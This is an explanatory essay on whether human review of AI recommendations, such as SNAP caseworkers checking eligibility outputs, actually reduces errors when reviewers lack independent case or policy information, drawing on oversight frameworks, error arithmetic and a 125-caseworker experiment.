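# Is a human in the loop a real safeguard when the reviewer lacks reliable information about the case?

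## What a human in the loop is and when it counts as a safeguard

A human in the loop is a person who must act on an AI system's output before it affects anyone. The output may be a recommendation, a score, an answer or a summary of a file. The person, here called the reviewer, may be a caseworker in a benefits office, an official who decides asylum claims or a doctor who assesses claims for an insurer. The reviewer is usually there to catch the AI system's mistakes before they reach the applicant.

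Scholars disagree about who counts as a human in the loop. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article on how the law treats such arrangements, include anyone who takes part in an individual decision that a person and an algorithm make together. Their definition covers a doctor who chooses whether to consult a diagnostic tool, and it deliberately includes people who merely rubber-stamp. Other writers count only a person with some meaningful influence on the result. On this point the broader definition is better because it leaves open whether the reviewer does any good, whereas counting only effective reviewers would make a human in the loop a safeguard by definition.

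A human in the loop is easy to confuse with two similar arrangements. A person who monitors a running system (a human "on the loop") can step in, but the system's decisions take effect without her approval. An appeal comes later, when someone contests a decision that has already reached them and an official examines it. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, includes a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg that separates approval, monitoring and examination after a complaint in this way. An agency may well have all three. The caseworker who approves decisions sees the case before any harm occurs, the monitor may see only samples or totals, and the appeals officer sees only the cases of people who complained, though she also hears their side.

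Whether a human is in the loop depends partly on how the task is described. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. No human takes part if the task is to move the car to the requested floor, but the passenger does most of the deciding if the task includes choosing the floor. Similarly, a caseworker who signs every benefits decision is in the loop, but if software has already picked which documents go into the summary on her screen, an automated step has shaped the decision before she starts.

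### What makes a step a safeguard

A human reviewer is a safeguard if their involvement leads to fewer or less harmful wrong decisions than the same AI system would make on the same cases without a reviewer. A reviewer can also turn a correct output into a wrong decision, so the comparison has to count the errors they introduce as well as those they correct. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for designing human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly judge effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

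Real comparisons of this kind are hard to find. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system named MIDAS to look for fraud. Without human involvement, it sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often did not check, charged those who did not answer with fraud, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues, drawing on Associated Press reporting, put the error rate of these accusations at 93%, against 44% where a human had reviewed them. The gap does not measure the effect of human review, because the cases that went to a person may already have differed from the others. The figures also cover only accusations, not fraud that went unnoticed. Even if review was a safeguard and accounts for the whole gap, more than four in ten of the accusations that passed it were wrong.

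### An example from food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, gives low-income households in the United States a monthly sum for buying food. The federal government funds it, and state and local agencies decide who qualifies. Agencies subtract certain expenses from a household's income before working out the benefit, so a deduction can raise the monthly payment. One deduction is for medical costs. Under *Excess Medical Deduction* (2026), part of the Georgia Division of Family and Children Services' SNAP manual, households with a member who is disabled or at least 60 years old can deduct medical costs above $35 a month. The rules of the USDA Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency in charge of SNAP, list the reasonable cost of transport to medical treatment as a deductible expense, and Louisiana's manual, *SNAP Deductions* (2026), calls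 for verification of that cost.

Suppose a woman of 67 applies. She spends $95 a month on taxis to a clinic and claims the $60 above the threshold. An AI system reads her application and papers and wrongly recommends that the caseworker refuse the deduction. This error could have happened in three ways.

In one version, the system has her age and receipts right but has applied the rule for younger applicants, who get no medical deduction unless they are disabled. A caseworker can't find the mistake by studying her papers, because it shows only when someone compares the recommendation with the manual. The caseworker needs policy information, meaning the current rules that govern the case and their exceptions.

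In another, the system has the rule right but has misread 1959 on her birth certificate as 1969, so it treats her as a woman of 57. To catch this, the caseworker needs case information, meaning the facts about this person, which may be in documents, an interview record, a medical file or a history of earlier claims. The manual doesn't contain them. Either mistake could put the same line on the caseworker's screen, "medical travel not deductible", so she may not be able to tell from the wording which one to look for.

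In the last version, the agency asked for proof of the taxi fares by a certain date, and the woman missed the deadline because she was in hospital. SNAP deadlines can be short. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to the programme, reports that Missouri instructs applicants to contact its call centre within five days of applying. Assume that the rules excuse a late reply for good cause, and that a hospital stay is good cause. The system has the right date, the proof was late, and the ordinary rule leads to refusal, but the file doesn't mention the hospital stay. To correct this, the caseworker must know that the exception exists, which is policy information. She must also learn of the hospital stay, perhaps through a phone call. The stay is information outside the record, which means a relevant fact that the caseworker can find out but that nobody has entered in the system.

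The division between rules and facts also appears elsewhere. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes software that checks whether California's food-assistance decisions are lawful, taking eligibility rules and data about actual cases as separate inputs. *Due Process on Hold* says SNAP call centres are difficult to staff because the rules are complex and staff need access to live case information.

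### Four conditions for effective oversight

Information is not all that a reviewer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be the reduction of risk, and ask what a person must have in order to reduce it reliably. They arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
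- **Epistemic access:** she has sufficient knowledge of her decision situation, including what is going wrong and which action would help.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on any course of action open to her and carry it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants what someone in her role ought to want, here to spare applicants wrong decisions.

By their definition, a person oversees effectively if and only if she meets all four conditions. The file with the misread birth year shows how each condition can fail while the other three hold.

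Suppose a caseworker spots the mistaken refusal, is alert and wants to correct it, but her software sends every changed decision back to the AI system, which restores the refusal. She lacks causal power. Sterz and colleagues call such override buttons "pseudo-options". A colleague in another office has an override that works and wants to use it well, but her screen shows the line "under 60" and not the birth certificate. She lacks epistemic access, so her conscientiousness doesn't help the applicant.

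Self-control is a less obvious condition. A caseworker who has seen the certificate and means to correct the year, but has not slept, might drift off and press "approve" from habit, as he did for the previous two hundred files. Sterz and colleagues have a similar worry about people who oversee fleets of self-driving vehicles, a job that may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The condition of fitting intentions fails when a reviewer is rested, knows that the refusal is wrong and could undo it in a minute, but does not want to write the report his office requires for every override.

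Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" vague because different settings demand different amounts of knowledge and power. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not require perfect knowledge. The caseworker, for example, needs the certificate, the age limit and some reason to look at both, but she does not need to know why the software misread a 5 as a 6.

They also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. If that is right, the caseworker who could not see the certificate is not morally responsible for the wrong refusal, even if her signature is on it. (Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this as an account of legal responsibility.)

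This is conceptual analysis, not an experimental finding. The four conditions describe the reviewer, while the comparison with no reviewer concerns outcomes. A caseworker who meets all four conditions adds nothing to accuracy if the AI system makes no mistakes in her cases. A comparison of outcomes may show that review is failing without showing why, and an organisation can then check the conditions for possible causes.

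Later work has adopted the four conditions and tried to make them usable. Langer and colleagues describe human oversight as the last layer of protection, which depends on the other layers and is sometimes divided among several people. They treat training, interface design and working conditions as enabling oversight rather than as part of it. They also hold that legal criteria alone cannot settle how much oversight is enough, so someone has to make a normative judgement.

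Gaube and colleagues, whose framework grew out of the same seminar, divide the conditions further. They connect epistemic access with monitoring and set three requirements for it: the information must be available to the reviewer, she must detect it, and she must interpret it correctly. The birth certificate may be in another database that she cannot open. She may miss it because it is on page 40 of a file that she has four minutes to read, or ignore it in plain view because she has come to trust the output (automation bias). Or she may read "1959" correctly but not know that the limit is 60. An office that notices only that its caseworkers "missed" the error might buy better screens even though the caseworkers needed a clearer manual. The framework also sets conditions for intervention. The reviewer must have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible within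 the time and cost that the situation allows.

The framework also separates three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, systemic oversight with patterns that call for a redesign or retraining, and compliance oversight with legal and contractual duties. In the example, a wrong rule may be easier to spot across many cases than in one. A single refusal looks ordinary to a caseworker, but an analyst who sees that hardly anyone over 60 has received the deduction since the last software update has good reason to suspect the rule. She would still miss the hospital stay, because nobody recorded it.

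Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The hiring case revealed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. This is some evidence that the template helps people find flaws on paper, but the exercise could not show whether oversight designed with it leads to fewer wrong decisions.

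### Other reasons for having a reviewer

An organisation may want a reviewer for something other than correcting mistakes. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, and complain that policymakers who insist on a human rarely say which one they mean. One role is correction, which takes three forms: fixing plain errors, such as the misread birth year; adjusting a sound general recommendation to unusual circumstances, such as the hospital stay; and counteracting bias.

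The other eight roles do not depend in the same way on spotting a wrong output. A reviewer may take over or halt the process when the system breaks down (resilience), give reasons for the decision (justification), or treat the applicant as a person rather than a set of data (dignity). She may answer for the result (accountability) or show that the authorities have done something about automation (a "stand-in"). She may also slow the process down (friction), preserve a job (a "warm body"), or connect the system with the people who use it (interface). One person can fill several of these roles at once.

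A reviewer who catches no errors may therefore still be worth having. Suppose the caseworker has neither the manual nor the birth certificate and signs the wrong refusal. If she has talked to the applicant, given the stated ground for refusal and left a name and number, the applicant is better off and better placed to contest the decision than after an unexplained refusal from a machine. This matters where the written notice is often the only public account of how the agency applied its rules, as *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* observes of California. People may also care about human involvement for its own sake. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which the perceived legitimacy of legal decisions fell as the involvement of AI rose. But human involvement can also make a wrong decision easier to accept.

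Some of these roles also depend on what the reviewer knows. If she does not know why the system recommended refusal, the reasons she gives are guesses after the fact. Crootof and colleagues think that a human can legitimately answer for a decision if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Without those, she becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang named a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a failure she could not have prevented. Sterz and colleagues similarly hold that responsibility requires epistemic access. Giving a person a hearing is different, because the reviewer can begin it knowing very little. The hearing may even supply what the file lacks, since an applicant who can explain why her receipts came late will probably mention the hospital.

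## Why a reviewer without independent information catches few errors

Of all the roles a reviewer can fill, correcting wrong outputs depends most on what she knows. A short argument suggests that many reviewers can't fill it:

1. A reviewer reduces error only if she corrects wrong outputs often enough to outweigh the right ones she spoils.
2. To do that, she must be able to tell wrong outputs from right ones.
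3. To tell them apart, she needs information about the case or the rule that the output has not already used correctly.
4. A reviewer who sees only what the system supplies often lacks such information.

If all four premises hold, such a reviewer will often fail to reduce error, however hard she works.

### When overrides do more good than harm

Suppose an AI system recommends yes or no in a large number of cases and is wrong in a share p of them. The reviewer corrects a share h of the wrong outputs (her catch rate) and turns a share f of the right outputs into wrong decisions (her false override rate). As a share of all cases, she removes p·h errors and adds (1 − p)·f. So she reduces the number of errors if and only if

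p·h > (1 − p)·f

The table works this out for 10,000 cases. The rates are invented, and estimating real ones is a separate problem.

| Reviewer | System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed (h = 70%, f = 3%) | 8% | 800 | 560 | 276 | 516 |
| Uninformed (h = 5%, f = 1%) | 8% | 800 | 40 | 92 | 852 |
| Informed (h = 70%, f = 3%) | 2% | 200 | 140 | 294 | 354 |

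The uninformed reviewer leaves 99% of correct outputs alone but still introduces more errors than she catches. When the system errs in 8% of cases, correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 11.5 to 1, so a reviewer reduces errors only if her catch rate is more than 11.5 times her false override rate. The uninformed reviewer's catch rate is only five times as high, while the informed reviewer's is about 23 times as high. But if the system errs in 2% of cases, the threshold rises to 49 times, and the informed reviewer also adds more errors than she catches. With these rates, the informed reviewer reduces errors only when the system's error rate is above about 4.1%.

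*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses the same accounting for a method that overrides the answer with the most votes. Accuracy changes by the number of rescues minus the number of regressions, divided by the number of cases. It also counts overrides that replace one wrong answer with another, which can happen when the decision is an amount but not when it is yes or no. For example, a caseworker might change a wrong deduction of $0 to $95 when the right amount is $60.

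A similar test applies when a model hands some cases to a person who decides them herself. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study in environmental AI, proves that handing over cases raises accuracy if and only if the person is more accurate than the model on those cases. With the informed reviewer and the better system in the table, 96.5% of the decisions are right after review, compared with 98% for the system alone.

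The second premise follows from the same condition. A reviewer who can't tell wrong outputs from right ones objects to both equally often, so h equals f and the condition becomes p > 1/2, which means she helps only if the system is wrong more often than right. The office would then do even better by reversing every output.

Review also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads entries from financial documents, derives a rule for when review is worth its cost. It is worth it only if q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the probability that the output is right, r is the probability of an error after review, c is the cost of reviewing one case and L is the loss from one error. For the informed reviewer and the weaker system, q is 0.92 and r is 0.0516, so c must be less than 2.84% of L. If a wrong decision does $1,000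 of harm, the office should spend less than $28.40 on each review.

### When wrongful refusals count for more

So far every error has counted the same, but a household wrongly refused food assistance may suffer far more than the public loses when one wrongly receives it. Suppose a wrongful refusal does w times as much harm as a wrongful approval.

If the reviewer checks only proposed refusals, each correction prevents a wrongful refusal and each false override creates a wrongful approval. The condition becomes

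w·p·h > (1 − p)·f

where p is now the share of proposed refusals that are wrong. Take 10,000 proposed refusals, of which 2% are wrong, and the informed reviewer. She corrects 140 wrongful refusals and creates 294 wrongful approvals. That is a bad exchange if both count equally, but a good one once w exceeds 2.1. If w is 3, the harm falls from 600 units to 474.

For proposed approvals, the weight moves to the other side, because a false override now creates a wrongful refusal:

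p·h > w·(1 − p)·f

Suppose the same reviewer checks 10,000 proposed approvals, of which 8% are wrong. She leaves 240 wrongful approvals and creates 276 wrongful refusals, so the number of errors falls from 800 to 516. But if a wrongful refusal does three times the harm of a wrongful approval (w = 3), total harm rises from 800 units to 1,068. An office that handles both proposed approvals and proposed refusals has to calculate the effect of review on each. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* similarly finds that, even for a reviewer who never errs, how likely a mistake must be before review is worthwhile depends on which answer the model gave.

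Counting a wrong refusal as worse than a wrong approval does little to justify a reviewer who can't tell correct refusals from wrong ones. If she overturns both at the same rate (h = f) and 8% of proposed refusals are wrong, she reduces harm only when a wrong refusal is more than 11.5 times as harmful as a wrong approval (w > 11.5). If the office values the two errors that way, it would do better to approve every application proposed for refusal without her review.

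### Sensitivity and readiness to object

A reviewer may catch few errors because wrong outputs look right to her, or because she has doubts but seldom acts on them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements from uncertain evidence, separates these two explanations. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose applying it to human oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They distinguish sensitivity, a person's ability to detect errors, from response bias, her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives. They argue that the theory also covers unfair outputs, provided that someone first chooses a standard of fairness.

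The theory assumes that each output gives the reviewer some impression that it is wrong. The impression is stronger on average for wrong outputs, but the two groups overlap. She objects when it passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width,

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The informed reviewer has a d′ of about 2.4 and the uninformed reviewer has one of about 0.7.

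If a manager tells the uninformed reviewer to be more critical, she can lower her threshold until she too catches 70% of the errors. But her sensitivity hasn't changed, so she also overrides about 44% of the correct outputs, and the total number of errors rises from 800 to roughly 4,270. A higher threshold would work better, but even the best possible one would prevent far less than one error in 10,000 cases, so for practical purposes she should approve everything.

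The informed reviewer has more to gain from choosing the right threshold. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) states that the best threshold depends on how common the thing to be detected is, how sensitive the detector is, and how good or bad each outcome is. When the system's error rate falls from 8% to 2%, she should therefore demand stronger evidence before she objects. At the threshold that minimises errors, she would catch only 34% of the wrong outputs but spoil only 0.24% of the right ones, and errors would fall from 200 to about 156. The increase to 354 happens because she keeps a threshold that suited a worse system, and to adjust it she has to know that the system has improved.

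Some deference to the system is also reasonable. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) finds that a person working with an automated classifier does best with two thresholds, one for each answer the classifier can give, each set to favour that answer. A reviewer shows automation bias if she ignores evidence against the output. If she has no such evidence, approving every output may be the best she can do, though it doesn't protect anyone from error.

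*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) suggests that recommendations can shift a person's threshold for accepting a conclusion without improving her judgement. In the experiment, 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked alone, while others had AI help that was right 70% of the time. Participants who received recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than those who worked alone, but the type of help had no significant effect on how well participants distinguished present themes from absent ones. Another group could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation. Its threshold did not differ significantly from that of people working alone, but it took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 for those who received a bare recommendation. The experiment tested how well people find themes, which may differ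 from how well they find an AI system's mistakes.

### What a reviewer can learn from the system's material

The third premise is that a reviewer needs information that the output has not already used correctly. Suppose a caseworker receives 1,000 recommendations with the same summary, "aged 57, not disabled, no medical deduction", and in 80 of these cases the software has misread the birth year. If she sees only the summary, those 80 cases look the same as the other 920. She can't tell which recommendations are wrong, so on average her catch rate equals her false override rate. If she rejects one in ten at random, she can expect to catch 8 errors and override 92 correct recommendations.

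A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, makes the point general. Let Y be the correct decision, M everything the system supplies about the case, and R the reviewer's judgement. The mutual information I(Y; M) measures how much, on average, knowing M reduces uncertainty about Y. The inequality states:

If Y → M → R, then I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; M).

The arrows represent the assumption that the reviewer's judgement depends on the truth only through the system's material, M. Under that assumption, she can't have more information about the correct decision than M contains. Rereading the material or asking a colleague who has the same screen adds none. Phoning the applicant does help, because it gives her information about the truth that doesn't come through M.

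*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar limit in terms of decisions. It defines the value of a signal as the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could achieve by using it, so a real person can gain at most this much from the signal. For a yes-or-no question, this value equals the mutual information when probability estimates are scored with log loss, a common scoring method.

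People may fall well short of such a limit. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) analyses an experiment in which the AI's predictions carried about 65% of the total possible information value. Decisions people made alone carried about 15%, and those they made with the AI's predictions carried only about 30%.

One important objection is that the reviewer may get more out of the material than the system did, which the inequality allows. If the caseworker's screen shows only "not deductible", she can't know more about the case than that output contains. If it also shows a scan of the birth certificate, she may read the year correctly where the software misread it, or apply the right age limit where the software used the wrong one. In both cases the answer was already in the material and the system had not used it properly, so the third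 premise still holds. But the objection does rule out the stronger claim that a reviewer who sees the same documents as the system can never improve on its output.

Experts may also have information that the system lacks. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) use human judgement to separate cases that an algorithm cannot distinguish. They find that algorithms often outperform people on average, but that human judgement can improve predictions in particular cases that can be identified in advance. They attribute the improvement to experts often drawing on "side information" missing from the algorithm's training data.

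It can be hard to tell whether an expert has extra information or makes better use of the same information. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) describes a setting in which an expert must have extra information if no model in a chosen class could have made her predictions. That inference is safe when the class includes every possible way of using the inputs, but with a narrower class, she might be using the same inputs in a way those models can't.

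Comparing accuracy also doesn't show whether a reviewer adds information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out that an expert can do so even if her predictions are poor overall. If she seems to add nothing beyond the available data, the paper suggests considering full automation, or at least giving her less freedom to override. That advice makes sense where accuracy is the only aim, but an office that also wants a reviewer to hear applicants or give reasons would lose some of that by following it.

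A reviewer can also find mistakes without an outside source by looking for contradictions. If a summary gives an applicant's age as 57 in 2026 and her birth year as 1959, a careful reader can see that something is wrong. But this works only for mistakes that make the summary inconsistent. If software misreads the year as 1969 and then calculates the age from it, the two entries will agree. Even when they don't, the caseworker still has to look at the certificate or ask the applicant to find out which one is false.

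### When the reviewer sees only what the system supplies

Whether a reviewer lacks the necessary information depends on what the office gives her. The fourth premise fits a caseworker with a summary and an "approve" button much better than one with the original file, the current manual and time to make phone calls.

The system can also restrict a reviewer by choosing which cases she looks at. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI flagging possible payment errors in the food-assistance programme for human reviewers to correct. When reviewers checked only the flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions met the study's target, even with every real error in those cases corrected. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 27. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect and reviewers corrected 80% of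 those flagged, 17 jurisdictions met the target without ordinary review and 25 with it.

These results depend on the simulation's assumed rates, and the combined arrangement adds a different kind of checking as well as better access to missed errors. Still, even when the AI flagged everything it could detect, it missed some types of error. A reviewer who opens only flagged cases will not look for those errors, however carefully she works.

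The first premise has an exception. A reviewer could reduce error without changing any outputs, because developers may take more care if they expect someone to check their system. Suppose this lowers the system's error rate from 8% to 7%. The uninformed reviewer then leaves 665 of the 700 errors and adds 93, for a total of 758. Without review, the system would make 800, so she counts as a safeguard despite her poor judgement.

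The opposite effect is also possible. Developers who count on a reviewer to catch mistakes may release a weaker system, and if its error rate rises to 9%, the office ends up with 946 errors despite having the same reviewer. Sterz and colleagues report a related concern among critics, that human oversight may merely legitimise imperfect AI systems. Deterrence is also less plausible when reviewers catch only one error in twenty, because a developer who knows this has little reason to fear them.

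### Why agreement can be weak evidence

When a reviewer approves a system's output, the office may treat the result as if two parties had examined the case separately and agreed. The value of that agreement depends on whether the reviewer has independent information, meaning information from a source unaffected by any mistake the system may have made.

Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. A flag from only one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the same person and their evidence is independent, the chance rises to 83.1%. If the doctor has no evidence of her own and repeats the AI's flag, the chance stays at 6.5% because her flag adds no information.

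The same reasoning applies to an office that reviews recommendations. Suppose the system is right in 92% of cases. A reviewer with her own source judges correctly in 90% of cases, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. When the two agree, they are right about 99% of the time:

(0.92 × 0.90) / (0.92 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.10) ≈ 0.99

Suppose she instead works from the system's summary, and half of the system's mistakes come from false facts in it. She can't see those mistakes, so she agrees with all of them. Her chance of agreeing with a wrong output rises from 10% to 55%, and the share of agreed decisions that are wrong rises from about 1% to about 5%. An office that looked only at the approvals could not tell these two reviewers apart.

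People often overlook such shared evidence, an error that Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. A person treats the AI's recommendation as independent of her own information, although both rest partly on the same facts, and so she counts those facts twice. In their mathematical model, this can make her decisions worse than if she had never seen the recommendation, even when the recommendation is informative.

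Overlap here means the share of the AI's pieces of evidence that the person already has. When overlap is low, the person and AI together do better than either alone over some range of AI capability. No such range exists with high overlap, and as the AI improves, the best arrangement changes directly from the person alone to the AI alone. A more capable AI that draws on the same pool of evidence doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap, because it picks up facts the person already has along with new ones. These results assume that the person ignores the overlap completely, so a reviewer who knows where her facts come from could do better.

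Offices can't fix the problem by tuning the AI system alone. *Systems with Human Monitors*, a signal detection analysis, treats a person and an automated monitor as observers of partly correlated noisy channels. It finds that setting the automated monitor's threshold to work best on its own does not give the best performance for the two together.

In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) show that a person who is unsure how good an AI is can still be certain of gaining from its predictions if they are at least somewhat informative and the AI's errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers. If the errors do go together, the AI must be more accurate, or her own judgement less accurate, for the gain to be certain. Byun and Wilder then looked for shared error in real forecasts.

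They then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.963, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship. For forecasts of social science experiment results, it was 0.216. Different prompts, including prompts that asked the models to argue against the usual view, turned a positive correlation negative in only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task.

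This evidence bears on review only indirectly. Byun and Wilder compare a person who has AI help with the same person working alone, but testing a safeguard requires comparing the system with human review to the system alone. A surprising event can also make all forecasters wrong in the same direction, even if they share no faulty source. In a benefits case, the correct answer often already exists in a document or manual, so a reviewer can get independent information by checking it.

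## When the reviewer lacks the correct rule

Looking up a rule helps an applicant only if the reviewer finds the version that governs her case. That can take some work, because no single document contains it. A legislature passes a statute that creates a programme and sets its main conditions, and an agency then issues regulations that fill in the details and have legal force. Caseworkers seldom need to open either, because they have a manual that restates the law as instructions. In California, Division 63 of the state's Manual of Policies and Procedures turns federal and state requirements into detailed food-assistance rules, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI*.

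Between editions of the manual, agencies send out circulars, letters or bulletins that announce a change or explain how to read a rule. They also grant waivers, which let a state or local office depart from a rule, often for a limited time. All these documents have effective dates. Suppose the threshold for the medical deduction rose from $35 to $40 on 1 October. A caseworker correcting the September benefit of the woman with the taxi receipts would need the old figure, even when working on the file in November.

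Policy information most obviously fails when it is out of date. In 2025, Congress passed H.R. 1, which ended SNAP eligibility for many immigrants, including refugees and people with asylum. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) gives this law as an example of why its own test questions on food assistance may need updating. A caseworker using a manual from before the change could tell a refugee that she qualifies and cite the manual as support. Current documents can also contradict each other, for example when a state's manual requires a form that federal regulations forbid the state to ask for.

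Software can also supply the wrong rule. Many policy chatbots search a collection of documents and pass the closest passages to a language model, which writes the answer. Nava, a company that builds tools for public services, made such a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles, and it has to search policy documents that often run to thousands of pages. If a search like this returns the paragraph on younger applicants and misses the one on people over 60, the answer will describe a real rule that doesn't apply to the woman with the receipts. A language model may also state a rule that no document contains. And when programmers write a rule into an eligibility system, one mistake in the code can affect every case of a certain kind.

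Some of these failures are easier to expose than others. The reviewer can expose an invented rule by asking for the page it appears on. An outdated rule does appear on a page, so she must also check its date. A rule for the wrong group appears on a page with a current date, and she will notice the problem only if she reads the conditions around it. When two documents conflict, she also has to know which one prevails, and she may reasonably assume it is the one her manager gave her.

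### An experiment with 125 caseworkers

Gosciak and colleagues tested how wrong advice about the rules affects people who already know a benefits programme fairly well. Between May and July 2025 they recruited 125 caseworkers, with about four years of experience on average, from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people with food assistance and other programmes. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's rules, and the researchers asked them not to use Google, chatbots or other outside help.

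The questions were meant to be hard. The researchers started from federal data on mistakes that state agencies had made in food-assistance cases, had GPT-4 draft questions about them, and had at least two quality-control experts verify each answer. The experiment used 89 of the resulting 770 questions. In one, which closely resembles the taxi example, the caseworker must say whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment.

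The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to a control group that saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a suggestion from a simulated chatbot beside each one. The researchers had generated the suggestions in advance with two OpenAI models, and reviewers had chosen the most helpful correct answer to each question and the most plausible wrong answer, if the models had produced one. This let the researchers set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels, from 24 correct suggestions out of 45 (53%) to all 45.

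The table gives the results by chatbot quality. The chatbot's average accuracy in each band can be calculated from the number of people at each level.

| Chatbot | Caseworkers | Chatbot's average accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | – | 49.0% |
| Low accuracy (53–73%) | 26 | 63.1% | 57.1% |
| Medium accuracy (80–93%) | 17 | 86.7% | 73.2% |
| High accuracy (96–100%) | 51 | 97.9% | 76.3% |

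Caseworkers with any chatbot scored 21 percentage points higher on average than those without one. Even the poor chatbots helped a little. The median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 seconds without them.

### How wrong suggestions affected the answers

The averages don't show what happened when the chatbot was wrong. The models had produced a usable wrong suggestion for only 35 of the questions, so Gosciak and colleagues compared answers on those. They also sorted the 35 questions into easy, medium and hard by how well the control group had done on them.

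| Questions | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 38.0% | 18.5% | 72.9% |
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 29.7% | 85.4% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 22.2% | 79.1% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 13.2% | 67.7% |

Over all 35 questions, a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 19.5 points. (The paper's text gives 18 points, which matches its results for only the caseworkers who passed an attention check.) Questions had four or five options, so random guessing would be right 20–25% of the time. Caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion did slightly worse than that.

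Caseworkers had little knowledge to lose on the hard questions, since even the control group did no better than chance. The results on the easy questions are more troubling, because wrong suggestions misled caseworkers who had the policy information they needed. Out of 100 caseworkers, about 75 would have answered an easy question correctly on their own, but only 30 did so after seeing a wrong suggestion, so the suggestion must have misled at least 45 of them.

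This figure may exaggerate the fall. It rests on four questions that the researchers called easy because the control group had scored well on them, and some of that success may have been luck. But a more reliable comparison also shows a fall. It uses three questions that appeared in every version of the test and that experts had rated easy, medium and hard beforehand. Caseworkers answered 58.1% of them correctly without a suggestion and 24.7% when given a wrong one.

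Rules with exceptions caused particular trouble. On four questions, including the one about medical travel, the right answer changed with some fact about the client, such as age or disability. The control group got 33.1% of these right, compared with 50.6% of the others. With a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell to 6.9%. Four questions are too few to establish the size of the effect, but a plausible explanation is that a suggestion stating the general rule sounds right to someone who half remembers it, and doesn't prompt her to ask about the client's age.

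The caseworkers showed little ability to tell a good chatbot from a bad one. When Gosciak and colleagues asked them afterwards how many suggestions they thought had been correct, their estimates had almost no correlation with the chatbot's real accuracy (0.04). They also did not agree with a poor chatbot significantly less often than with a good one. Their earlier habits were a better predictor of whether they would agree. For each additional percentage point of agreement earlier in the test, a caseworker was about 0.7 percentage points more likely to accept the next suggestion. Accepting fewer suggestions did not mean that a caseworker was better at picking the correct ones.

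Years in the job were only weakly related to accuracy, so an office can't assume that senior staff know the manual from memory.

### The underreliance plateau

Caseworkers improved as the chatbot did, but they began to fall behind it once it reached about 80% accuracy, and above 90% the gap was wide. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", meaning that people consistently perform below the quality of the AI help available to them. Even with a chatbot that was always right, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly, when copying its answers would have given them 100%.

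The control group had scored 22% on hard questions, so the chatbot helped caseworkers a great deal. Whether caseworkers would make a good safeguard depends on how they compare with the chatbot alone. The experiment's results can be read as a test of review, though it wasn't designed as one. When a suggestion was wrong, caseworkers gave the right answer 18.5% of the time, which is their catch rate. When a suggestion was right, they gave a wrong answer 21.3% of the time across all questions, which is their false override rate. At those rates, they would reduce errors only if more than about 54% of the chatbot's answers were wrong. On the 35 questions alone, their false override rate was 27.1%, which raises the threshold to about 59%. The least accurate chatbot in the experiment was wrong 47% of the time, which is below both thresholds.

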